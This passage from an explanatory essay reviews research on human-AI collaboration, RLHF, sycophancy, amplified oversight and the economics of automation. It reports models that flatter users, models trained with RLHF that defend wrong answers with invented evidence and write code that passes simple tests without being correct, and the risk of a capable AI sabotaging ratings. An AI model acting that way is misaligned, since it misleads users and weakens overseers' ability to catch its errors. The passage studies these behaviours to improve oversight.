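4. So the model learns to collaborate with people.

The first premise is less true than it used to be. Sharma, McCain and colleagues write in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that human feedback is still central, but that developers now often add artificial training data generated from written principles. In AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of human raters, usually by applying such principles. For tasks with checkable answers, developers can reward a model for writing programs that pass tests or proofs that a proof checker accepts. People still write the principles and the tests, but they no longer judge each answer.

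For high-stakes decisions, training on outcomes may be an improvement over training on human ratings, because a biopsy result doesn't depend on whether the doctor liked the program's answer. The selective labels problem remains, since only patients who were sent for a biopsy have a result. Shapira and colleagues see the biases of human raters as a reason to consider other kinds of feedback. They also suspect, but did not test, that models become more sycophantic (inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy) when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the question. If they are right, giving doctors more direct influence over training could make a model worse at correcting their mistakes.

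### When approval and accuracy come apart

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people approve more of answers that are correct. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and 10 minutes to judge each program.

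After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one version of the passage task, people accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 65 per cent after it. For programs, that share rose by 18 percentage points. The model trained on the passage task learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The model trained on programming wrote code that was harder to read and passed people's simple tests without being correct.

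In these experiments the reward captured approval, as the second premise requires, but the third premise failed. The models were tiny by current standards. People with more time might have caught more errors, though doctors and child protection staff are often short of time too. The next section covers ways of helping people judge difficult answers.

Persuasive errors are a particular problem for teams. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist kept their own answer on half of the scans where only they were right, and the team scored 86.4 per cent. If a more persuasive program halved that share and nothing else changed, the team would score 84.4 per cent, just below the 85 per cent the program scores alone.

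Sycophancy has also affected widely used products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The paper also cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues examined the reward as a possible cause of sycophancy. They added a hint to factual questions that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

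A reward model then picked the best of several replies, which is another way to optimise for reward. Picking from more replies made agreement more common when the reward favoured agreement, and rarer when it favoured correction. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the reward.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's mistake. In the example of the wrong diagnosis, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference and keep agreement at the starting model's 20 per cent. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement with errors from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. But developers can apply it only if they know when the user is wrong, which is easy to tell for trivia questions and much harder for bail decisions.

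Users may not object to flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality.

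The experiment shows only that flattery changed people's judgement, because nobody knows who was at fault in those conflicts. A companion experiment used written disputes in which online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. The sycophantic reply increased participants' belief that the user was right by 62 per cent, and participants again preferred it.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use. They had an AI system check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", a risk that users would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the AI make a decision that should reflect their own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate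 or severe potential.

Ratings were also above average for conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the AI. They were well below average where users had acted against their own values because of what the AI said, often with signs of regret. This makes sense because people can lower a rating only for harm they have noticed.

A reward model does not necessarily reproduce these ratings. Sharma and colleagues had an Anthropic reward model choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing by reward did not make such answers much more or less common. The ratings are therefore a warning against training on raw approval, but weaker evidence about how Anthropic's training affects Claude. Some of the deference may also have been reasonable, as following a good doctor's advice can be.

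### Finished answers and useful questions

RLHF usually rewards one reply at a time, which can discourage a model from asking questions. Suppose a doctor asks what dose of an antibiotic to prescribe but doesn't mention the patient's kidneys. A rater who compares two replies may prefer the one that gives a definite dose to the one that asks about kidney function. But if the standard dose suits only 70 per cent of such patients, asking first could lead to a better prescription, though it would take one more exchange.

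Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, instead reward each reply according to how the whole conversation is likely to turn out. During training, a program simulates the next few turns after each possible reply. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and has a goal that the model can't see, such as a particular article the user wants to write. Each simulated conversation gets a score:

success at the task − penalty for length + an AI judge's rating of the interaction

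A reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that follow it. Looking two turns ahead struck a good balance between better results and the amount of simulation needed.

Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this way. They compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask clarifying questions. The table shows results with simulated users for one of the four versions they trained.

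| | Before training | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity of document to the user's goal (BLEU score)** | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| **Programs that passed the tests** | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| **Maths problems solved** | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The gains are modest in absolute terms, but training helped more than instruction. The instructed model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

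In a study, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three models. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But the participants rated their own documents, so the study again measured approval and had no independent check on quality.

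CollabLLM could also ask too many questions. On questions from outside its training, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. But it directly answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones, compared with 96 per cent for GPT-4o. An emergency doctor might soon stop using a model that responded to more than a quarter of clear requests with a question.

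Another difficulty is that a good result at the end of a conversation doesn't show which turn produced it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second model to predict how conversations will turn out, and use it to give each turn a score. They then divide the final reward among the turns:

share for one turn = e^(its score / η) / sum of e^(score / η) over all turns

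If three turns score 2, 1 and 0 and η is 1, they receive 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the reward. A smaller η gives the highest-scoring turn a larger share. When three experts chose the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, the learned scores matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance.

In one test, a model questioned a simulated patient and then gave a diagnosis and a recommendation. An AI judge gave the untrained model 26 points, a model trained only on the final result 66, and a model trained with turn-by-turn rewards 72. With the same training algorithm, accuracy in maths tutoring was 26 per cent with rewards for the final result and 31 per cent with turn-by-turn rewards.

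The medical test shows how different the two roles for people can be. Software played both the patient and the judge during training, so no person rated the answers. The model still learned to work better with a patient, but it made the diagnosis itself, and no doctor took part. Taking a good history is one of the skills that might justify keeping a doctor in the team, so a model that works better with patients may leave doctors with less to do.

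The hopeful argument would be incomplete even if its first three premises were true, because a model could serve a patient's goal of getting well without leaving any decision to a doctor. Whether a doctor keeps a role depends on how the hospital uses the model as well as how developers trained it.

### Learning from a partner

A good collaborator also has to distinguish helpful suggestions from bad ones. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) gives the example of a group testing the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The cards show U, S, 8 and 9. One member plans to turn over U, and another suggests turning over 8 as well. The suggestion is wrong because the rule allows anything on the back of an 8. The group should turn over U and 9.

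Nath and Krishnaswamy prove that standard preference training is generally not the best way to prepare a model for a partner whose suggestions influence its actions. Their alternative rewards success at the task but penalises the model for responding differently than it would if told that the suggestion would not help. A helpful suggestion can still be worth following if the gain outweighs the penalty. This method improved results on two group tasks, though all the partners in training were AI agents.

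People can adapt as well. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, object that RLHF adjusts the AI to people and treats people as fixed. In their navigation game, where a program again stood in for the human, 85.5 per cent of attempts succeeded when both partners adapted, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI did.

### The trade-off between agreeing and correcting

An AI may lose people's trust if it corrects their errors instead of agreeing with them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) studies this conflict with a simple model of how people use advice. In the model, people ignore the AI when they feel confident and follow it with probability r when they feel unsure, where r is the share of confident cases on which the AI agrees with them. An AI that often contradicts people when they feel confident therefore has less influence when they feel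 unsure.

Suppose a doctor is confident about 500 of 1,000 patients and is correct on 95 per cent of them. On the other 500, the doctor alone would be correct half the time.

| | Agreement on confident cases (r) | AI's accuracy on unsure cases | Team's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI trained to agree** | 95% | 70% | 820 |
| **AI trained to correct** | 60% | 90% | 845 |
| **Both strengths together** | 95% | 90% | 915 |

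With the second AI, for instance, the doctor follows the advice on 60 per cent of the unsure cases and is right on 74 per cent of all the unsure cases (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5).

Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that if the model that agrees best with people differs from the one that is most accurate on the cases people are unsure about, no single model can match both the first's agreement and the second's accuracy. If the two aims also pull a model's settings in opposite directions, each further gain in agreement reduces that accuracy by a larger amount as the model approaches the best possible agreement. The loss is greater when people's confident judgements are less reliable.

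The proof covers simple models that use the same few settings for every case. A larger model might detect which cases people feel sure about and treat them differently, as in the last row of the table. The trade-off is therefore a real difficulty for simple models, but the theorem does not establish that a large language model must face it.

The proposed remedy is to train two models, one to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be right where they are unsure. For each case, the person sees advice from whichever model is more confident. The test used photographs of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five breeds of dog, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

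| | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| **One model trained for its own accuracy** | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| **One model trained for the team's accuracy** | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| **Two models** | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The best team was a person working with the two models, but the two models scored 7.5 points higher on their own, so this is augmentation without complementarity. The comparison with single models also favours the pair, because the researchers stopped training early, at about human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute. A fully trained single model might have been much more accurate.

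The researchers simulated these team decisions using a pilot study's estimates of human accuracy and confidence, along with the method's assumptions about how people behave. One of those assumptions, that confident people ignore advice, is doubtful. In Kovach and colleagues' face-guessing experiment, people with strong initial views changed their answers most when the AI contradicted them. If confident doctors also listen to advice, an AI that agrees with them to keep their trust will let through mistakes it could have prevented, much as a sycophantic model would.

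No one has tested whether any of these training methods improves real high-stakes decisions. Wu and colleagues hope that medical AI will learn to consult an expert when it is unsure, but their human study was about writing. The trials with doctors described earlier mostly compared doctors with and without a model, so they can't show how the model's training affected the result. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to one of two versions of the same model, one trained on single replies and the other on whole consultations, and compare each team with its doctors alone and its AI alone. Researchers would need to judge the decisions by patient outcomes rather than doctors' ratings, because doctors might favor the version that agreed with them more.

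## Combining human and AI judgement to supervise AI

People who rate a language model's answers also make high-stakes decisions. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may harm one patient, while a rater who approves one helps train a model that thousands of doctors may use. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a flawed answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. As models improve, their answers also get longer and more complex, which makes flaws harder for raters to spot.

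In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) study "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI, even AI that surpasses them at the task. An AI assistant can help a rater find evidence or flaws, or software can take some ratings from people and others from an AI. In both cases, people have to keep correcting the AI's mistakes.

### Why a second AI is not enough

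Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have one AI check another. The check fails whenever both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept the same 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 10 per cent, approximately, and since the checkers agree on these claims, nobody is warned.

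Pairing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the judgements of 15 open models from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another type, shared mistakes rose slightly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, though its questions had yes-or-no answers, which inflates the correlations.

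Jain and colleagues also argue for keeping people involved because the right answer to some questions depends on what people want, and because a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings. The first reason doesn't apply to questions of fact, and the second only justifies keeping people who could notice the sabotage.

### Checking facts with an AI assistant

Jain and colleagues tested both ways of combining judgements on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for real users. Trained fact-checkers had already determined which sentences were accurate. The AI rater, also a version of Gemini, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

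Online workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote, while the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the workers' majority vote 71.3 per cent. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3 per cent accuracy, which is complementarity because it beats either alone. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off on the same sentences, so this figure is probably slightly too high, though combining the verdicts at a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

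They then gave separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences.

| What workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| **Search results and quotations** | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| **Those plus reasoning and verdict** | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45 per cent figure is implied by the others in its row.) The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing a verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. When workers saw only the verdict, the drop in their accuracy on cases the AI got wrong was not statistically significant. Workers who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts did about as well as those with no help, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it. Offering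 a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

Only the quotations helped workers when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. In a further experiment, combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of workers who saw quotations reached 91.3 per cent accuracy. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided workers' accuracy had risen to 82.7 per cent across all the sentences. The quotations then made no significant difference on the 280 hard sentences, and showing the AI's full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy on them from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. Using the AI's confidence to choose between its verdict and the workers' still worked, reaching 90.3 per cent with unaided workers.

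Fact-checking may suit this approach unusually well. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the items the researchers compared. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, a gain too small for the study to confirm. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance.

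### Opportunity and risk

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of tasks closer to real AI supervision. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items from 8 datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. For each item, three people answered without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. The most common answer in each group counted as the human answer.

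Without help, people were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3 per cent.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 498 | 127 |
| **People wrong** | 155 | 220 |

Only people were right on 12.7 per cent of items, which Shi and colleagues call the "opportunity", and only the AI was right on 15.5 per cent, which they call the "risk". Adding the opportunity to the AI's accuracy gives the "oracle accuracy", 78.0 per cent.

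People were a better partner for Sonnet than a second model was. The error correlation between people and either model was about 0.41, against 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. On the items held back for testing, the oracle accuracy was 74.9 per cent for the two models together and 79.1 per cent for Sonnet with people, even though the people were less accurate than either model. Among simple household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet caught only 2 that people accepted. (People were also more likely to refuse safe tasks.)

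### How help made people repeat the AI's mistakes

In the first kind of help, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short justification, and the rater chose one or gave a different answer. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid which one Sonnet favoured, to discourage raters from simply following the AI.

In the second, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest blank. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review. This was meant to focus raters' effort on the parts where Gemini was unsure.

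| | All items | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers (Sonnet)** | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| **Smaller questions (Gemini)** | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Raters' overall accuracy barely changed with help, but raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 per cent of items, so the opportunity fell from 12.7 to about 7.1 per cent and the oracle accuracy from 78.0 to about 72.4 per cent. The same calculation for Gemini gives a fall of about 5 points, although its help made raters 2 points more accurate. A developer who looked only at raters' overall accuracy would have adopted a tool that reduced how much raters could add to the model's accuracy.

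People also became less accurate at judging safety. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, their accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and to 84.9 per cent with smaller questions.

Raters who were shown several candidate answers still tended to follow the AI's preferred one, even when it was wrong. On the deception items where Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11 per cent of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one. In one item, a chatbot had answered a medical question in a way that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, which matched the answer key. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called it honest, although one of the candidates was right.

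People often had little to do on the smaller questions. In a quiz about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96 per cent of these smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

Most of the doctors in the earlier trials made the opposite mistake by rejecting good advice. They had their own expertise and had often committed to an answer before the AI gave one, which may explain the difference.

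### Why confidence did not identify the corrections

Shi and colleagues also tested rules that chose between the human and AI answers after both had responded. Some rules picked whichever answer had higher confidence, and others used the human answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of adjusting that measure and a pairing of people with a model. Even with the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or AI alone, whichever was better. A rule chosen in advance would probably do slightly worse.

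This comparison is demanding because the better source varied between datasets. Across all test items, choosing between Sonnet and unaided people reached 68.0 per cent, against 67.0 for Sonnet alone. This one-point gain is a small part of the 12 points available.

The confidence scores were too weak a guide to which answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were compared, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Adjusting the scores to match average accuracy did not necessarily make them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model can also be consistently wrong. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on its consistency kept those wrong answers.

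Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. This method and the one based on consistency together missed about 59 per cent of the available human corrections on the tasks about deception and unsafe actions, but only 3 or 4 per cent on the other tasks.

### How far the results reach

The comparison between helped and unhelped raters was not a randomised experiment. The researchers collected the groups' answers in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill. But less skilled raters would probably have done worse on every kind of item, whereas the helped raters did worse than the unhelped raters where the model was wrong and better where it was right. The help itself explains this pattern more easily than a difference in skill does.

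Some of the loss on factual questions may be due to unusually poor advice. The assistants could not search the web, unlike the models whose errors defined the "model wrong" items. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the study can't show which kind is worse.

The researchers chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70 per cent, to leave room for improvement, so the opportunity is probably smaller in ordinary use and with stronger models. A clearer instruction might also have removed some of it. About 96 of the roughly 500 human corrections came from culture quiz questions where Sonnet had marked several answers as true, although nearly every question had only one true answer. For the 800 items about users' preferences, the raters did not see the earlier conversation, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes reasonable.

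Finally, the raters were online workers, not specialists. Specialists might resist bad advice better, or catch errors that neither the workers nor the models noticed.

### Keeping human judgement independent

Human judgements that are independent of the AI's are useful only when people are right often enough. Someone who tossed a coin would make errors unrelated to the AI's, but there would be no way to tell which tosses to trust. The aim is therefore to help people judge more accurately without drawing them towards the AI's mistakes.

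Showing evidence without a verdict is the most promising method so far, because workers in Jain and colleagues' study used the quotations without adopting the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the method further but did not test it themselves. It may be harder to apply to deception, where the evidence is the conversation itself and the choice of which passages to highlight could itself suggest a verdict.

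Another suggestion is to ask people for an answer before showing them advice. Among doctors this did little to improve the final decision, but a developer can store the first answer and combine it with the AI's. This preserves the person's independent judgement even if the advice later changes their mind. Asking first takes more of the rater's time, and the developer still needs a good rule for choosing between the answers.

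An AI critic could point out specific flaws for people to check. Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming and logic problems, with weaker AI models as judges. In three of five critic-judge pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just repeating it. No people took part, and the candidate-answer experiment suggests that busy raters may not check the criticism.

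People can catch an AI's errors in some settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people checking whether court cases met a series of legal requirements. Unaided, they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they outperformed it on most. They caught most of its mistakes, and they lost less accuracy by adopting its errors than they gained from its good advice. Checking one requirement at a time may have made mistakes easier to see, though smaller questions had no such effect in Shi and colleagues' study.

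None of these methods helps when the AI is confidently wrong and no person sees the mistake. A developer who sends people only the AI's uncertain answers could also send them a random sample of its confident ones, without showing the AI's verdict. The sample would show how common confident errors are and whether people can still recognise them, though it would miss most of the errors themselves.

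## Why organisations replace or assist human decision-makers

Checking a sample of an AI's confident answers takes people's time, as does every other way of keeping a person involved. An organisation that cared only about errors and wages would let the AI decide alone if

(errors the person prevents − errors the person adds) × cost of an error < cost of the person's time

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the radiologist corrected 40 of the AI's errors and rejected 26 of its correct answers, a net gain of 14. Suppose a clerk who reviews an AI's decisions on lost parcels does exactly as well. The table uses invented costs and covers 1,000 cases of each kind.

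| | Parcel claims | Cancer scans |
|---|---|---|
| **Net errors prevented** | 14 | 14 |
| **Average cost of an error** | $30 | $20,000 |
| **Value of the person's judgement** | $420 | $280,000 |
| **Cost of the person's time** | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| **Cheaper choice** | AI alone | Keep the person |

The clerk is worth paying only for claims where a mistake costs more than about $71, so the delivery company could automate small claims and send the clerk the large ones.

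High stakes don't always favour keeping a person, because they raise both the benefit of a person who improves the decisions and the harm from one who makes them worse. In the other version of the scan example, the radiologist corrected 40 errors but rejected 52 correct answers, adding 12 errors overall. The hospital would pay $10,000 and incur an extra $240,000 of harm, whereas a clerk with the same record would add only $360 of harm.

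The choice also depends on who bears the cost of errors. If the hospital paid only 3 per cent of the cost of its mistakes, the radiologist's 14 corrections would save it $8,400, less than the $10,000 it pays for the radiologist's time. The hospital would automate, and patients would bear nearly all of the harm.

As AI gets cheaper and produces more, people's time becomes a larger part of the total cost. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Better models also leave fewer errors for a person to prevent, so the costs and benefits of human involvement are both shifting in favour of automation.

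### Jobs made of many tasks

The comparison covers one decision, but a job consists of many tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built an influential account of automation on this fact. In their models, either people or machines perform each task. Automation transfers tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. Demand for labour can rise again if lower costs lead customers to buy more, or if innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

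Suppose a radiology department divides its spending equally among ten tasks, of which staff do eight and machines do two. If machines take over two more, the staff's share of spending falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Total staff pay stays the same only if spending grows by a third or staff gain new tasks to replace the ones they lost.

Radiology is a well-known test of predictions about automation. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10 per cent in a decade. Employers had 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, and the average salary rose 9 per cent in a year to $571,000 in 2025.

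AI has not replaced radiologists, partly because reading images is only one of their tasks. They also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Even within image reading, most AI models look for a single finding in one type of image, according to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Demand has also grown, partly because the population is ageing and AI has made scans quicker and cheaper to produce. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

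But the job figures don't show that radiologists improve on the AI's decisions. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so a hospital would have good reason to employ radiologists even if they added more errors than they prevented. Hinton has since said that his prediction was only about image analysis, and the job figures can't show whether that narrower claim was right.

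Employers can also reduce their need for people without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical knowledge. Anthropic and its customers use AI unusually heavily, so other employers may not see the same changes.

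### Technology that makes expertise more valuable

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They point out that expertise earns high pay only if it is useful and scarce. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job within three days.

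Four of their five kinds of technology can be illustrated with an electrician's work. The example for expertise-levelling technology comes from medicine.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of existing expertise |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour-augmenting** | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | May rise or fall |
| **Capital-augmenting** | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
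| **Automating** | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| **Expertise-levelling** | Blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, experts may lose |
| **Task-creating** | Fibre-optic networks | Rises, because the work needs new expertise |

A better tool can lower an electrician's pay if the price of the work falls faster than output rises. New tasks are the surest source of demand for expertise and matter greatly in the long run. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

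The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in the definition. Spreading a capability to more workers makes it less scarce, and so tends to make it less valuable. When schools taught everyone to read, the few who already could lost the premium they had earned for it, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers.

This objection shows that "pro-worker" is a poor guide to which AI a hospital should adopt. A program that let nurses diagnose as accurately as doctors could save lives in a town without a doctor, but it would not be unambiguously pro-worker because it would expose doctors to competition. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that technologies outside their definition can still be good for society, but the definition does not include effects on patients.

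### Tools that automate and tools that collaborate

Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, classify tools by whether the user needs expertise. A dishwasher or an automatic gearbox does its job without any, whereas a stethoscope is useless to someone with no medical training. AI can be either kind of tool, but they argue that it can't be both at once in the same task, and that a failed automation tool makes a bad collaboration tool because it can hinder the expert who has to make up for its failures.

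One of their examples is CheXpert, the program in the experiment with 227 radiologists. Its developers built it to read X-rays as a radiologist does, but without the patient's history. Two doctors who disagreed could have looked for the reason, but CheXpert gave radiologists only a probability that they couldn't discuss with it, so all they could do was weigh its estimate against their own.

Their other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended. The pilots, who had little recent practice flying by hand, faced at least 19 warning and caution messages and put a flyable aircraft into a stall. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot keeps flying throughout,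 so there is no sudden handover if the display fails. Airlines have found that tail strikes and burst tyres are less common when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing.

The argument is strongest where a person must take over at a moment's notice, and weaker where an organisation can tell in advance which cases the AI handles well. GPT-4o was a mediocre fact-checker, but letting it decide the statements it was confident about and giving people the rest produced complementarity. A partly reliable program can therefore be a good partner if nobody has to supervise all its work.

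Autor and Manyika also expected that AI would not be ready to take over expert work for most of the next decade. That already looks doubtful for diagnosis from written records. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone did far better than doctors who saw its suggestions.

### The argument that markets favour replacement

If collaboration is often better than automation, companies should be able to make money by selling collaborative tools. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the market supplies too few of them. Combined with a related argument about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, their case runs as follows:

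1. Benchmarks mostly score AI working alone, so developers try to build AI that does well alone.
2. Organisations that buy AI gain by saving wages, even when the saving is larger than the benefit to society.
3. Neither developers nor buyers pay the full cost when human expertise loses its value.
4. So the market produces more replacement, and less assistance, than would be best for society.

The point about wages depends on rents, which economists define as the part of someone's pay that exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays a worker $60,000 a year who could earn $45,000 in another job. A machine that does the same work for $50,000 saves the firm $10,000. But society spends $50,000 on the machine to free up labour worth only $45,000, so it is $5,000 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target work that pays such rents for automation.

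Taxes can have a similar effect. If a reviewer prevents $1,100 of errors for $1,000 in wages, keeping the reviewer makes sense. If payroll taxes raise the employer's cost to $1,200, automating is cheaper, although the extra $200 goes to the government and uses no additional labour. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the American tax code burdens hiring much more heavily than investment in algorithms.

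The claim about lost expertise is plausible but harder to measure. A hospital that trains a radiologist pays for skills that other hospitals may later use, so it has too little reason to count the loss of those skills when it stops training people. The claim about benchmarks is also incomplete, because developers care about customers as well as test scores, and customers can pay for help with decisions.

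The conclusion is too general for high-stakes decisions. Medicare's payment rule and uncertainty about who would be liable if an AI missed a disease both push American hospitals towards keeping radiologists. Whether the market automates too much or too little in a given field depends on whether the pressures to automate are stronger there than the pressures to keep people.

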